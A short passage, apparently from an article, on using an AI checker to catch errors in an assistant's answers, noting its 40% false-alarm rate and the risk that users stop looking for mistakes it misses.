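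So the AI had noticed problems that experts overlooked. But the other 40% were false alarms, and the judge was less reliable when it called a claim false than when it confirmed one. When the assistant and its checker disagree, someone has to decide which to believe, and an office worker who can't tell whether a precedent is real may not know how.

A developer could run an AI checker on every answer and rely on users to report the errors it misses. Users would benefit from seeing fewer errors, but they would also have less reason to look for them. The low correlations between people's mistakes and those of AI models suggest that some users who were looking could still recognise errors the checker missed.
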